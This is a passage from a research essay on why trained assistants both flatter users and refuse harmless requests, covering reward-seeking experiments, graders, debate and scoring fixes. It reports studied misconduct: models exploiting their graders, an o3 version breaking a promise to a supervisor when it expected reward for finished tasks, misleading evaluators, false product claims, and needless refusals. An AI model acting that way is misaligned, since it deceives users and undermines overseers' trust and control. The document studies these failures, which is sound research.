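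A model can therefore learn both faults from graders that disagree. Suppose users rate flattery 0.4 points above honesty and a needless refusal 1 point below an answer, while a safety grader scores flattery and honesty equally but rates the refusal 1 point above the answer. If the safety grader supplies 30% of the total reward, flattery earns 0.28 points more than honesty, and refusing earns 0.4 less than answering. If it supplies 70%, refusing earns 0.4 more than answering and flattery still earns 0.12 more than honesty, so training encourages both. If a developer uses the safety grader only on risky-looking prompts, it no longer reduces flattery's advantage in ordinary chat, and the model could end up flattering freely there and refusing whenever a topic sounds dangerous.

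The wording of models' refusals also suggests that users' votes aren't the only influence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 responses and found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds, the kind Arena voters punish most. Strong training on such votes should have made this wording rare. But models could have copied it from fine-tuning examples, without any safety grader rewarding it.

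### A model that works out what its judge wants

The case for a common cause rests on the idea that a model may learn what judges are and how to satisfy them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). A reward-seeking model internally represents its grader in some way and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can score well without being reward-seeking, just as a dog can learn to sit without knowing why its owner wants it to.

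The two are hard to tell apart, because a model that follows its developer's wishes and one that follows its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught models that the grader and someone else wanted opposite things. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. For a feature $f$, such as using double quotation marks, the measure is

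$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers } f \text{ and users don't} \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when users prefer } f \text{ and the grader doesn't}.$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader over users. The grader's and users' preferences must conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers also trained the belief into the model instead of stating it in the prompt, since models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test.

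They applied this method to several versions of o3 from one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, against both users and OpenAI's leadership. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to its grader in particular, not to authority in general.

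The difference was larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found it couldn't finish its task without the tool. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. With the preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%.

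A model like this could produce both flattery and over-refusal. It would agree with a mistaken user if it expected a reward for pleasing users, and refuse a defender's security question if it expected a safety grader. It would do neither if it expected a grader that rewards blunt corrections and useful security advice. It also wouldn't always please the user. In one test, a late version of o3 answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers.

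This evidence comes mostly from coding, where Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to be strongest because coding tasks give clear clues about what earns a reward. They suggest that in ordinary chat, where most flattery occurs, the same model might rely on simpler rules about user satisfaction. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that might teach a model to over-refuse.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project by the blogger vigji (2026), applied the method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, but didn't reproduce the effect. Yang and colleagues had found that Olmo 3 agreed with users' opinions more often after this stage, so agreement can apparently grow without a detectable rise in reward-seeking. However, a small project could miss a weak effect, and the two tests may have used different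 versions of the model.

### Why varied training might matter

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, training on a wider variety of tasks favours strategies that work across many of them, such as reward-seeking. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, with enough variety, reward-seeking outcompetes other strategies even when it starts out very rare.

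If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works for only one kind earns a reward in at most 1% of the steps, while working out what the grader rewards can earn one in every step. If training covers only one kind, the trick is just as useful and probably simpler to learn.

Developers train assistants on chat, safety prompts, coding and much else, so this argument gives some reason to expect the most heavily trained models to develop a general habit of satisfying judges. It doesn't show that this habit causes their flattery or refusals, because narrow habits could still cause either one wherever they score well enough.

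### Habits that need no idea of a judge

Flattery that looks strategic may be only a shortcut. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. The model was rewarded only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion.

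When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. A model that can't do the sum has a 25% chance of being right if it guesses among four options, and at least a 50% chance if it follows such a suggestion. Following suggestions therefore earned more reward, even though no judge favored agreement.

Soubki and colleagues describe the change with an equation from evolutionary biology. It has the same form as the covariance formula Shapira and colleagues use for sycophancy, but covers any trait of a model's answers. Under this equation, a trait can spread merely because it often accompanies correct answers, just as a harmless feature of an animal can spread alongside a useful one.

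The same reasoning applies to refusals. Suppose 80% of the dangerous-sounding requests in training are harmful, and a perfectly informed grader rewards only correct decisions. A model that can't tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones is right 80% of the time if it refuses them all and 20% if it answers them all, so it learns to refuse them all. Fine-tuning can create refusal triggers in this way too.

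Some real refusals look like habits of this kind. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish and loving their people. Llama 3 8B replied that it couldn't provide a response that might seem discriminatory. The newer Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. These refusals displease the user and prevent no harm, so a competent judge of either kind would rate them poorly. A learned reaction to certain words is the simpler explanation, though a model might also choose to refuse if it expected a crude grader.

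The arithmetic experiment is limited evidence about flattery. The model was tiny, and the prompts attributed the suggestions to "another person", so the model was relying on a tip more than pleasing the user. The experiment shows that deference can grow without a biased judge, but not that most flattery in large assistants arose this way.

### Do the two faults rise and fall together?

If both faults had one cause, models that flatter more should often refuse more too. If they came from opposing judges, models that flatter more should often refuse less, at least where developers differ mainly in how much weight they give each judge. Each of the large tests covered here measured only one of the two faults. Al Hasan and Biswas measured needless refusals, and Hong and colleagues measured sycophancy.

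Both tests included two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and held its position in a debate for an average of 0.83 turns out of five. Llama refused 3.7% and held its position for 2.44 turns. Qwen refused less and gave in sooner, which fits the idea of opposing judges, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

Refusal habits seem to persist within families of models. On a benchmark of statements about demographic groups, the rate of needless refusals stayed between about 6% and 9% from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and was consistently lower in Qwen models. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that developers' training objectives matter more than a model's size or design. But the difference between families wasn't statistically significant, and on another benchmark Llama's rate fell by two thirds between versions.

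Even sycophancy doesn't behave like a single trait. Besides debates, Hong and colleagues tested questions that assumed a stereotype, which the user kept defending. GPT-4o held out for 4.67 turns in debates but only 1.23 on stereotypes. Gemma 2 9B held out for less time in debates (3.25 turns) but longer on stereotypes (2.36). A study that correlated flattery with refusals could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which test it used.

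The two judges also conflict in the stereotype test, where the user wants agreement and a safety grader would want an objection. In five of six comparisons, the assistant version of a model gave in to the user sooner than its base version, so later training didn't make most of these models' objections more persistent. Gemma was the exception and held out about twice as long after tuning. The test doesn't show whether models also abandon outright refusals under pressure, since they were supposed to challenge the stereotype, not decline to answer.

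An experiment that reduces one fault and measures the other would be more informative than a correlation. Hong and colleagues did the first part by telling models to avoid sycophancy. With that instruction, GPT-4o held out for 2.97 turns instead of 1.23 on stereotypes, and for slightly longer in the other settings. A drop in needless refusals under the same instruction would support a common cause. If refusals increased, the model might simply have become more willing to oppose the user.

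### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence leaves three main explanations. A model may have a general habit of reacting to surface cues, agreeing when a user states an opinion and refusing when a request contains a word that sounds dangerous. It may have learned to work out what its judge wants. Or it may have learned two unrelated biases, one from users who like agreement and another from safety training.

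| Test | Surface habit | Learned model of the judge | Two unrelated biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only what the model believes its grader rewards | Neither fault changes | Both change to suit the grader | Neither fault changes |
| Train the model to ignore users' wrong suggestions | Flattery falls, and refusals may fall too | Flattery falls where the model expects the same grader | Only flattery falls |
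| Give users' votes more weight in training | Depends on which cues then earn rewards | Flattery rises and refusals fall | Flattery rises, and refusals fall only if the votes cover risky prompts |

Flattery can rise as refusals fall either because a model has learned to work out what its grader wants or because it has two unrelated biases, so comparing finished models can't show whether these are one failure or two. Changing a model's beliefs about its grader is the clearest test of whether it has learned to work out what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues consider their method general enough to study other tendencies. A researcher could teach one copy of an assistant that its grader rewards agreement while its developer wants corrections, teach another the reverse, and then count how often each agrees with a mistaken user. The researcher could do the same for dual-use requests, teaching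 one copy that its grader rewards refusals while its developer wants useful answers, and another the reverse.

For now, explaining flattery and over-refusal as two separate biases or habits takes fewer assumptions than tracing both to a learned model of the judge. Each fault can arise without such a model, and users' votes push the two in opposite directions. A learned model of the judge becomes more plausible as reinforcement learning grows longer and more varied, so the answer for a 2024 chatbot may not hold for the strongest assistants of late 2026.

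## Does giving judges more information stop them from punishing correct answers?

Better information usually makes judges more accurate, provided they have time to use it and the answer they're judging can't distort it. But most experiments measure how often judges accept wrong answers, and few measure how often they reject correct ones. Most methods also show judges whether a claim is true, which helps against sycophancy, but not why a user is asking, which matters more for over-refusal.

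### A judge that never saw the story

RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People judged its work from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

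| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved before | Wrong work approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Users' votes on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions | People's ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct work barely changed. However, the reward models for the story questions couldn't reward correct answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that these models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The model in training received stories cut so short that it couldn't have answered 86 to 88% of the questions from them, and could only guess and argue well.

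Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and gave both the reward model and the model in training the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. Because both models received the full story, we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain. They didn't rerun the human evaluations or the other two versions. Wen's results still show that people can miss well-argued errors, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such errors.

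Giving judges the facts helps only if they also have time to check them. Wen's human evaluators had the story, but even before RLHF they misjudged over 40% of the answers. They had three minutes, and a typical story was about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

### Ratings after the consequences are known

A rater can also wait to see how the advice turns out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a chatbot that advises shoppers. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which models have it. In ordinary training, the rater scores the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends. In RLHS, the shopper first decides whether to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater scores the chatbot after seeing the result. A language model also played the shopper and the rater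 during training.

They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Utility was −1 for buying something unsuitable and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
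| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

Users rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't, and users discovered this only after buying.

Hindsight corrects misplaced encouragement better than misplaced caution. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so if the chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a suitable television, their second rating couldn't have reflected the mistake. Liang and colleagues also tested training with full hindsight, which could expose such mistakes, but real customers seldom learn whether a product they didn't buy would have suited them.

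Training on hindsight ratings had only a small effect on sycophancy outside shopping. On a general sycophancy test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the model trained on hindsight ratings 0.667. Because all the training was about shopping, these scores measure how far its effects carried over to other topics. They don't show what would happen if raters learned the outcome of advice based on a user's false belief.

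### Why inaccurate outcomes can still help

The simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate, as long as the chatbot can't influence the errors. Liang and colleagues suggest ensuring this by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Suppose that a good outcome scores +1 and a bad one −1, and that the simulator gets the outcome right with probability $q$ whatever the chatbot said. Advice with a true average value of $v$ then receives an average score of

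$$q\,v + (1-q)(-v) = (2q-1)\,v.$$

At $q = 0.8$, every score shrinks to 60% of its true value, but better advice still scores higher. The ranking reverses only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time, which could happen on a topic where it makes systematic errors. For example, a simulator that made the same mistake as the patient about Richter's would predict that the wrong treatment works.

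The theorem that imperfect news can't keep a sufficiently patient mechanic in business doesn't apply here, because no single low score stops a model from being used. Noise in the judges' information weakens the reward for a correct answer without making a wrong one more rewarding.

Hörner and Onuchic find a similarly gradual effect for a judge who compares two speakers once. If her own estimate can be off by up to $\varepsilon$, she picks the informed speaker with probability

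$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}.$$

This gives 67% for $\varepsilon = 1$, 79% for 0.5 and 89% for 0.25. The informed speaker can tell the truth in equilibrium at every level of accuracy, and a better estimate only helps the judge recognise the truth. The mechanic's problem could return outside training if regulators or customers would abandon a developer after one more visible failure.

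### Tests and reference answers

When a program or an expert can establish the right answer, the judge doesn't have to rely on how a response looks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

Tests are only as useful as their coverage of the task. The ordinary reward for programs used only the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. After training on that reward, the model could produce wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The model's program for the same problem before training passed 58.3%, but the evaluators' tests revealed errors only in that earlier program.

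Reference answers can extend this approach to questions that a program can't check. For the story questions, three to five people with no time limit established the correct answer. Wen and colleagues consider these labels too expensive for large-scale training. Such labels also don't exist for many of the questions on which models overpraise users, such as moral ones.

Shapira and colleagues argue that a reward meant to track correctness is badly specified if it still favours agreement. But fixing the reward may not remove deference. In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, a model rewarded only for correct answers learned to follow users' suggestions because the suggestions were usually right. To prevent that, the training data would also need to include enough questions where the user's suggestion is wrong.

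### Critics and debaters

A second model can point out errors that a judge would miss. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems. A critic then agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the judge also saw the solver defend its answer without a critic.

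The critic improved judging in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. If the solution is a program, for example, an objection might name an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge did less checking with a critic than without one. It is plausible that these differences explain when a critic helps, but five pairings are too few to establish it.

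Most of the benefit came from catching mistakes. In the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions, but they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Claude Opus 4.5 may be a partial exception. With no arguments to read, it tended to reject solutions, and the largest shift in its verdicts was towards accepting correct ones. A critic that is free to agree might help a judge that rejects too many correct solutions. One critique produced most of the gain, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

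Debate can also help people whose initial beliefs are wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing for opposite sides, and chose again.

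Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, a statistically significant gain. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy after a debate was still modest, and may have been no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that about 92 people read the debates, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 47% to 68%.

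Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Gemma 3 4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, it was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after. A judge that firmly holds a false belief may treat good arguments on both sides as support for it.

Training on debates has had some success. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provided the first evidence that models trained on debates exploit their judge less than models trained on an AI judge's ordinary feedback. They also cite an experiment on mathematical reasoning in which training on debates raised accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

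In Hörner and Onuchic's model, no form of debate improves on a simple comparison of two answers. The judge can check the speakers only against her own rough estimate, so further debate gives her nothing new to test. This fits the finding that critics help when they supply something the judge can verify.

### Raters who didn't write the prompt

An easier change is to have someone other than the user rate the answers. This should reduce sycophancy if, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, the bias is strongest when users rate answers to their own prompts.

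Suppose people who hold a false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If users with the belief rate the answers they receive, the reward gap in favour of agreement is about 1.4. If the raters are outsiders, 10% of whom share the belief, they choose agreement 35% of the time and the gap is about −0.6, so training favours the correction. If 40% share it, the choices split evenly and the gap is zero. Independent rating therefore works best against uncommon errors. It won't remove a preference for answers that seem supportive, which Shapira and colleagues think raters may have even when they don't share the user's belief.

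The evidence on this conjecture is indirect. The GPT-4o update fits it, but OpenAI changed several things at once. Wen's two reward models for the story questions offer another rough comparison. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena users, who judge answers to their own prompts, and the other on ratings of arguments about assigned questions. Approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 points with each. But this isn't a fair test, because neither reward model was given the story and the questions didn't include a user's opinion.

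A simple, direct test would be to ask people to write questions about things they believe, have both the writers and outsiders compare the same pairs of answers, and train a separate reward model on each group's choices. If reward models favour agreement mainly because judges share the writer's beliefs, the model trained on the outsiders' choices should favour it much less.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

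Peer prediction is a method from economics for encouraging honest reports when nobody can check them. It rewards a report for helping to predict what another respondent will say.

In the patient's case, a predictor might think there is a 50% chance that a second doctor will reject the patient's diagnosis. After reading a well-reasoned correction, it raises this to 80%. If the second doctor does reject the diagnosis 80% of the time, the correction improves the prediction by an average of

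$$0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

on a logarithmic scoring scale. An answer that only repeats what the patient said adds nothing to the prediction and earns zero. This would favour the correction without anyone seeing a biopsy result.

The method fails if the second respondent also gives in to the patient. Suppose it agrees with the patient 90% of the time, and the predictor learns this only by reading an agreeing answer. Agreeing then scores about 0.37, almost twice what the correction scored before. Hiding the patient's opinion from the second respondent would prevent this, but it wouldn't prevent an error that both respondents learned from the same training data. These numbers illustrate the incentive and don't show how well the method would work in a real assistant.

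### When the unseen fact is the user's purpose

For dual-use requests, most of these methods leave the judge without the fact that matters.

| Method | What it reveals about a user's purpose |
|---|---|
| Hindsight | Little, because people rarely record what happened after the answer |
| Tests and reference answers | Whether the answer is accurate, but not how the user will apply it |
| Critics | Clues in the request that the judge missed |
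| Independent raters | Less than users know about themselves |
| Peer prediction | Nothing, if the other respondents can't see the purpose either |
| Context and written rules | A great deal, if the context is true |

Independent raters are less attached to a user's false belief than the user is, but only the user knows why they asked the question.

Hindsight has a different problem here, because harms and benefits aren't recorded equally often. Suppose a model answers 1,000 dual-use questions. In 990 cases the answer helps legitimate work and is worth +1, and in ten it helps an attacker and is worth −50. The true total is +490. If investigators trace one attack in ten to the model but only one in a hundred helped users reports the benefit, the recorded total is about −40. This uneven reporting can reverse the scores, whereas the earlier noise affected good and bad outcomes equally and only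 shrank them. More data won't correct the bias. A simulation doesn't help much either, because it depends on an assumption about whether the user is a defender or an attacker, which the judge also has to guess.

In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that stating the context strongly affected whether people considered it safe to answer a harmful-looking request. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's summary, the test pairs each of 450 requests with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each combination. Models' responses often differed from people's judgments, and commercial models' responses did so particularly when the context made the request safe. A grader given only the request could not tell the safe case from the unsafe one.

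More context can also make judges stricter. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026) reports an exploratory study of financial and health advice from three leading models. Evaluators who knew the user's circumstances rated the same answers as significantly less safe than evaluators who didn't. Giving judges more information therefore won't always reduce refusals, and sometimes it shouldn't, because advice that suits most people can harm someone vulnerable.

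With written rules, a grader can check what the developer allows instead of deciding for itself whether a topic sounds dangerous. The rules are enough when the request alone determines whether an answer is allowed, as it did for many of the prompts in OpenAI's rule-based experiment. When permission depends on who is asking, the grader also needs evidence about the user.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, first checks the agent's decision against recorded policies and authorisations. If these don't settle the matter, an AI grader decides whether a refusal was justified. This grader can't answer "ambiguous", although a separate grader for unsafe actions can. It therefore has to choose even when the evidence is insufficient, and its verdict may again depend on how the request looks.

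Context also helps only if attackers can't easily fake it. Suppose 5% of people asking how to exploit a flaw are attackers, and 60% of attackers but only 30% of legitimate users say they have authorisation. That claim raises the chance that a user is an attacker from 5% to 9.5%. Now suppose the developer verifies credentials, which 30% of legitimate users and 0.3% of attackers have. A verified user has only about a 0.05% chance of being an attacker, so a judge can safely reward a full answer. But the chance that a user without credentials is an attacker rises from 5% to 7%, so the other 70% of legitimate users, such as students and hobbyists, look slightly more suspicious.

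## Can scoring be changed so that withholding a good answer no longer pays?

Developers can score answers so that a model gains nothing by always refusing or always agreeing, even if the judge learns nothing new about the user. Several designs do this, but a model can often still score well with a vague answer or with flattery that the judge misses. Researchers have mostly tested each design on either sycophancy or over-refusal, not both.

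### Scoring two prompts as one

The mechanic's problem would disappear if motorists could see his whole rule for choosing repairs, and a matched pair of prompts gives a judge a similar view of how a model chooses what to answer. XSTest, for example, pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. A developer could score the pair as a single item, giving a point only if the model answers the harmless question and declines the dangerous one. The judge wouldn't have to guess anyone's purpose, because whoever wrote the pair already decided which question was dangerous.

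For sycophancy, the pair could be the same factual question asked by two users, one who believes the right answer and one who believes a wrong one. The model earns the point only if it gives both users the right answer.

| Policy | Score if each answer counts separately | Score if the pair counts as one |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 50% | 0% |
| Always answer | 50% | 0% |
| Refuse half the time at random | 50% | 25% |
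| Answer the harmless request and decline its twin | 100% | 100% |
| Always agree with the user | 50% | 0% |
| Always contradict the user | 50% | 0% |
| Give the right answer to both users | 100% | 100% |

Joint scoring therefore removes the reward for blanket refusal, blanket agreement and needless contradiction. However, it can reward random refusal. If a model refuses harmless requests at rate $a$ and dangerous ones at rate $b$, its expected score is $(1-a)\,b$. A model that can't tell the two apart has $a = b$, so it scores best by refusing half of all requests at random. Developers would have to watch for models that refuse erratically.

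Existing tests of refusal have such pairs but score the two halves separately. Yuan and colleagues also wrote a single-question test with 340 harmless prompts and 240 dangerous ones, many of them minimally changed twins. Qwen2-VL refused the most dangerous prompts (about 91%), against 84% for Llama 3.3 and 81% for DeepSeek-R1. It also fully or partly refused 27% of the harmless prompts, going by the breakdown by type of prompt, while the other two refused about 5% and 4%. (The study's text gives 57% for Qwen2-VL, which would make the contrast larger.)

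These rates limit what a joint score could have been. If every prompt had a twin, Llama 3.3 would have scored between 78% and 84%, and DeepSeek-R1 between 77% and 81%. Qwen2-VL, which looks safest on dangerous prompts alone, would have come last, with between 63% and 73%.

Personal disputes have no answer key, but a grader can still check whether a model gives the same verdict whichever side the user takes. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models both sides of the same moral conflict. In 48% of cases, the models told each side that it wasn't in the wrong, which would score zero if the two answers were graded together. But a model that always blames both parties equally would get full marks for consistency without considering the dispute.

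Joint scoring also matters when a user objects to an answer, because a test that counts every changed answer as sycophancy rewards models for keeping wrong answers. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues separated changes to a right answer from changes to a wrong one. Models changed to a right answer in 43.5% of cases and to a wrong one in 14.7%, so penalizing every change would have penalized about three good changes for every bad one. A fair test pairs a case where the model starts out right and the user is wrong with one where the user is right.

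Pairs have a more basic limit with dual-use requests. A network defender and an attacker can ask about a persistence mechanism in the same words, and no model can treat identical prompts differently. The writer of the pair would have to add context that separates them, and an attacker could then copy it. A model may also learn to recognize the edits that test writers tend to make instead of what makes a request harmful.

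Lu and colleagues used contrasting prompts in a related way, before safety training begins. They took 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble dangerous ones, along with 500 dangerous prompts, and trained a middle layer of the model to represent the two groups differently, with the most weight on the examples whose representations were most alike. They kept the later layers fixed, then trained the model to refuse in the usual way. Since XSTest was also one of their five tests of over-refusal, the result on it is weak evidence of how the model handles new prompts, and the other four tests are better evidence.

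### A price on needless refusals

A simpler change is to subtract points whenever a model refuses a request that the developer's rules allow. OpenAI's researchers did a crude version of this and cut over-refusal sharply by adding refusals marked as bad to their safety data.

In the earlier 80/20 illustration, the judge scored every suspicious-looking answer at −0.2, so withholding all of them scored higher. Suppose the developer labels some training requests as harmless and scores refusals of those at −0.3. A model that recognises harmless requests will answer them, because −0.2 is better than −0.3, and will keep withholding harmful answers, which carries no penalty. The model then behaves well even though the judge is no better at telling harmful answers from harmless ones.

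A model that can't recognise harmless requests reacts differently, because a penalty can correct a bad incentive but can't help the model tell requests apart. Withholding everything now scores $0.8 \times (-0.3) = -0.24$ on average, which is worse than −0.2, so the model answers everything, including the harmful requests. If nobody can label the requests and the developer applies the 0.3 penalty to every refusal, even the more discerning model will answer everything.

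In training, a large enough finite penalty will stop a model from withholding good answers, because the model has no future business to protect. A higher penalty for needless tune-ups wouldn't stop a mechanic who cares enough about future business.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out the equivalent for sycophancy. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, they subtract a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees:

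$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda^{\star}(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

As before, $A$ marks agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing answers and of corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among trained models that agree no more often than the starting model, this value of $\lambda$ produces the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would have given. The penalty is the same for all agreeing answers, so training can still favour the clearer or better-written answers of each kind.

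If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, then $m_1/m_0 = e^{\beta}$ and the penalty is exactly 1, however strong the optimisation is. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training still agrees 20% of the time afterwards.

The right penalty is harder to find when rewards are uneven. In the earlier example with mild and grovelling agreement, the formula gives a penalty of 0.78 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.96 at $\beta = 5$, even though the negative average gap suggests that no penalty is needed.

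Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt takes too much computation for large-scale training, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. This keeps the rate of agreement steady only on average. Suppose a model initially agrees 20% of the time on each of two prompts, and agreement outscores the alternative by 0.5 points on the first and 1.5 on the second. At $\beta = 2$, a shared penalty of about 1.15 keeps the average at 20%, but agreement falls to 6% on the first prompt and rises to a third on the second.

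The penalty also only returns agreement to its starting rate, which may be as high as the Llama 3.1 base model's. A developer could use a larger penalty. With a one-point gap and $\beta = 2$, a penalty of 2 would lower agreement from a starting rate of 20% to about 3%.

But someone has to know which users are wrong. If the developer applied the penalty to every prompt that contains an opinion, it would also penalize agreement with users who are right. Suppose agreeing with those users normally scores 1.5 points more than contradicting them. With a penalty of 2 points, needlessly contradicting them would score half a point more than agreeing.

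### Detecting agreement

The scorer must also detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as grader, a small model trained for the purpose, or a linear probe, which is a simple formula that estimates agreement from the model's internal activity. They expect all three to be noisy, because people often imply their opinions and a neutral answer can look like a soft endorsement. A model trained against a noisy detector tends to learn to exploit its mistakes.

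A modest error rate in the detector can undo most of the penalty's benefit. Suppose that agreeing answers score one point higher than other answers, the penalty is one point, and the detector misses the subtlest 30% of agreeing answers. A model that started at 20% agreement would rise to 42% at $\beta = 2$, and the detector would miss about three quarters of those agreeing answers. At $\beta = 5$, agreement would reach 92%, compared with 97% without a penalty.

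Some evidence suggests that the approach works under light optimization pressure. According to Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy with best-of-$N$ selection. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one, and Shapira and colleagues describe their remedy as theoretical.

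In Morris's economic model, the advisor lies partly because the decision maker can't pay her for being right. On prompts where the truth is known, the agreement penalty serves the same purpose as that payment would. It can offset a rater's bias without anyone having to find out whether the rater was suspicious, mistaken or just pleased.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

In August 2025, OpenAI described a new approach to dual-use requests in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI had previously trained its models to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. The new method, used for GPT-5, scores the answer instead, penalising violations of the safety rules according to their severity and rewarding other answers for how helpful they are. A refusal can earn some credit if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative.

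The method works without knowledge of the hidden state when one answer is right for everybody. An explanation of where persistent malware hides and how to remove it helps a defender a great deal and an attacker very little, so the judge doesn't need to know who asked. The method doesn't help the mechanic, because no repair suits both faults. It also doesn't help a model when a defender needs working exploit code to test a system, because any answer that meets the need would also be dangerous if an attacker received it.

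OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, its earlier reasoning model, and also ran controlled experiments that changed only the safety training. It reported that answers were safer, especially for dual-use prompts, and substantially more helpful overall, and that the remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, and the results depend on graders that can recognise both harm and helpfulness.

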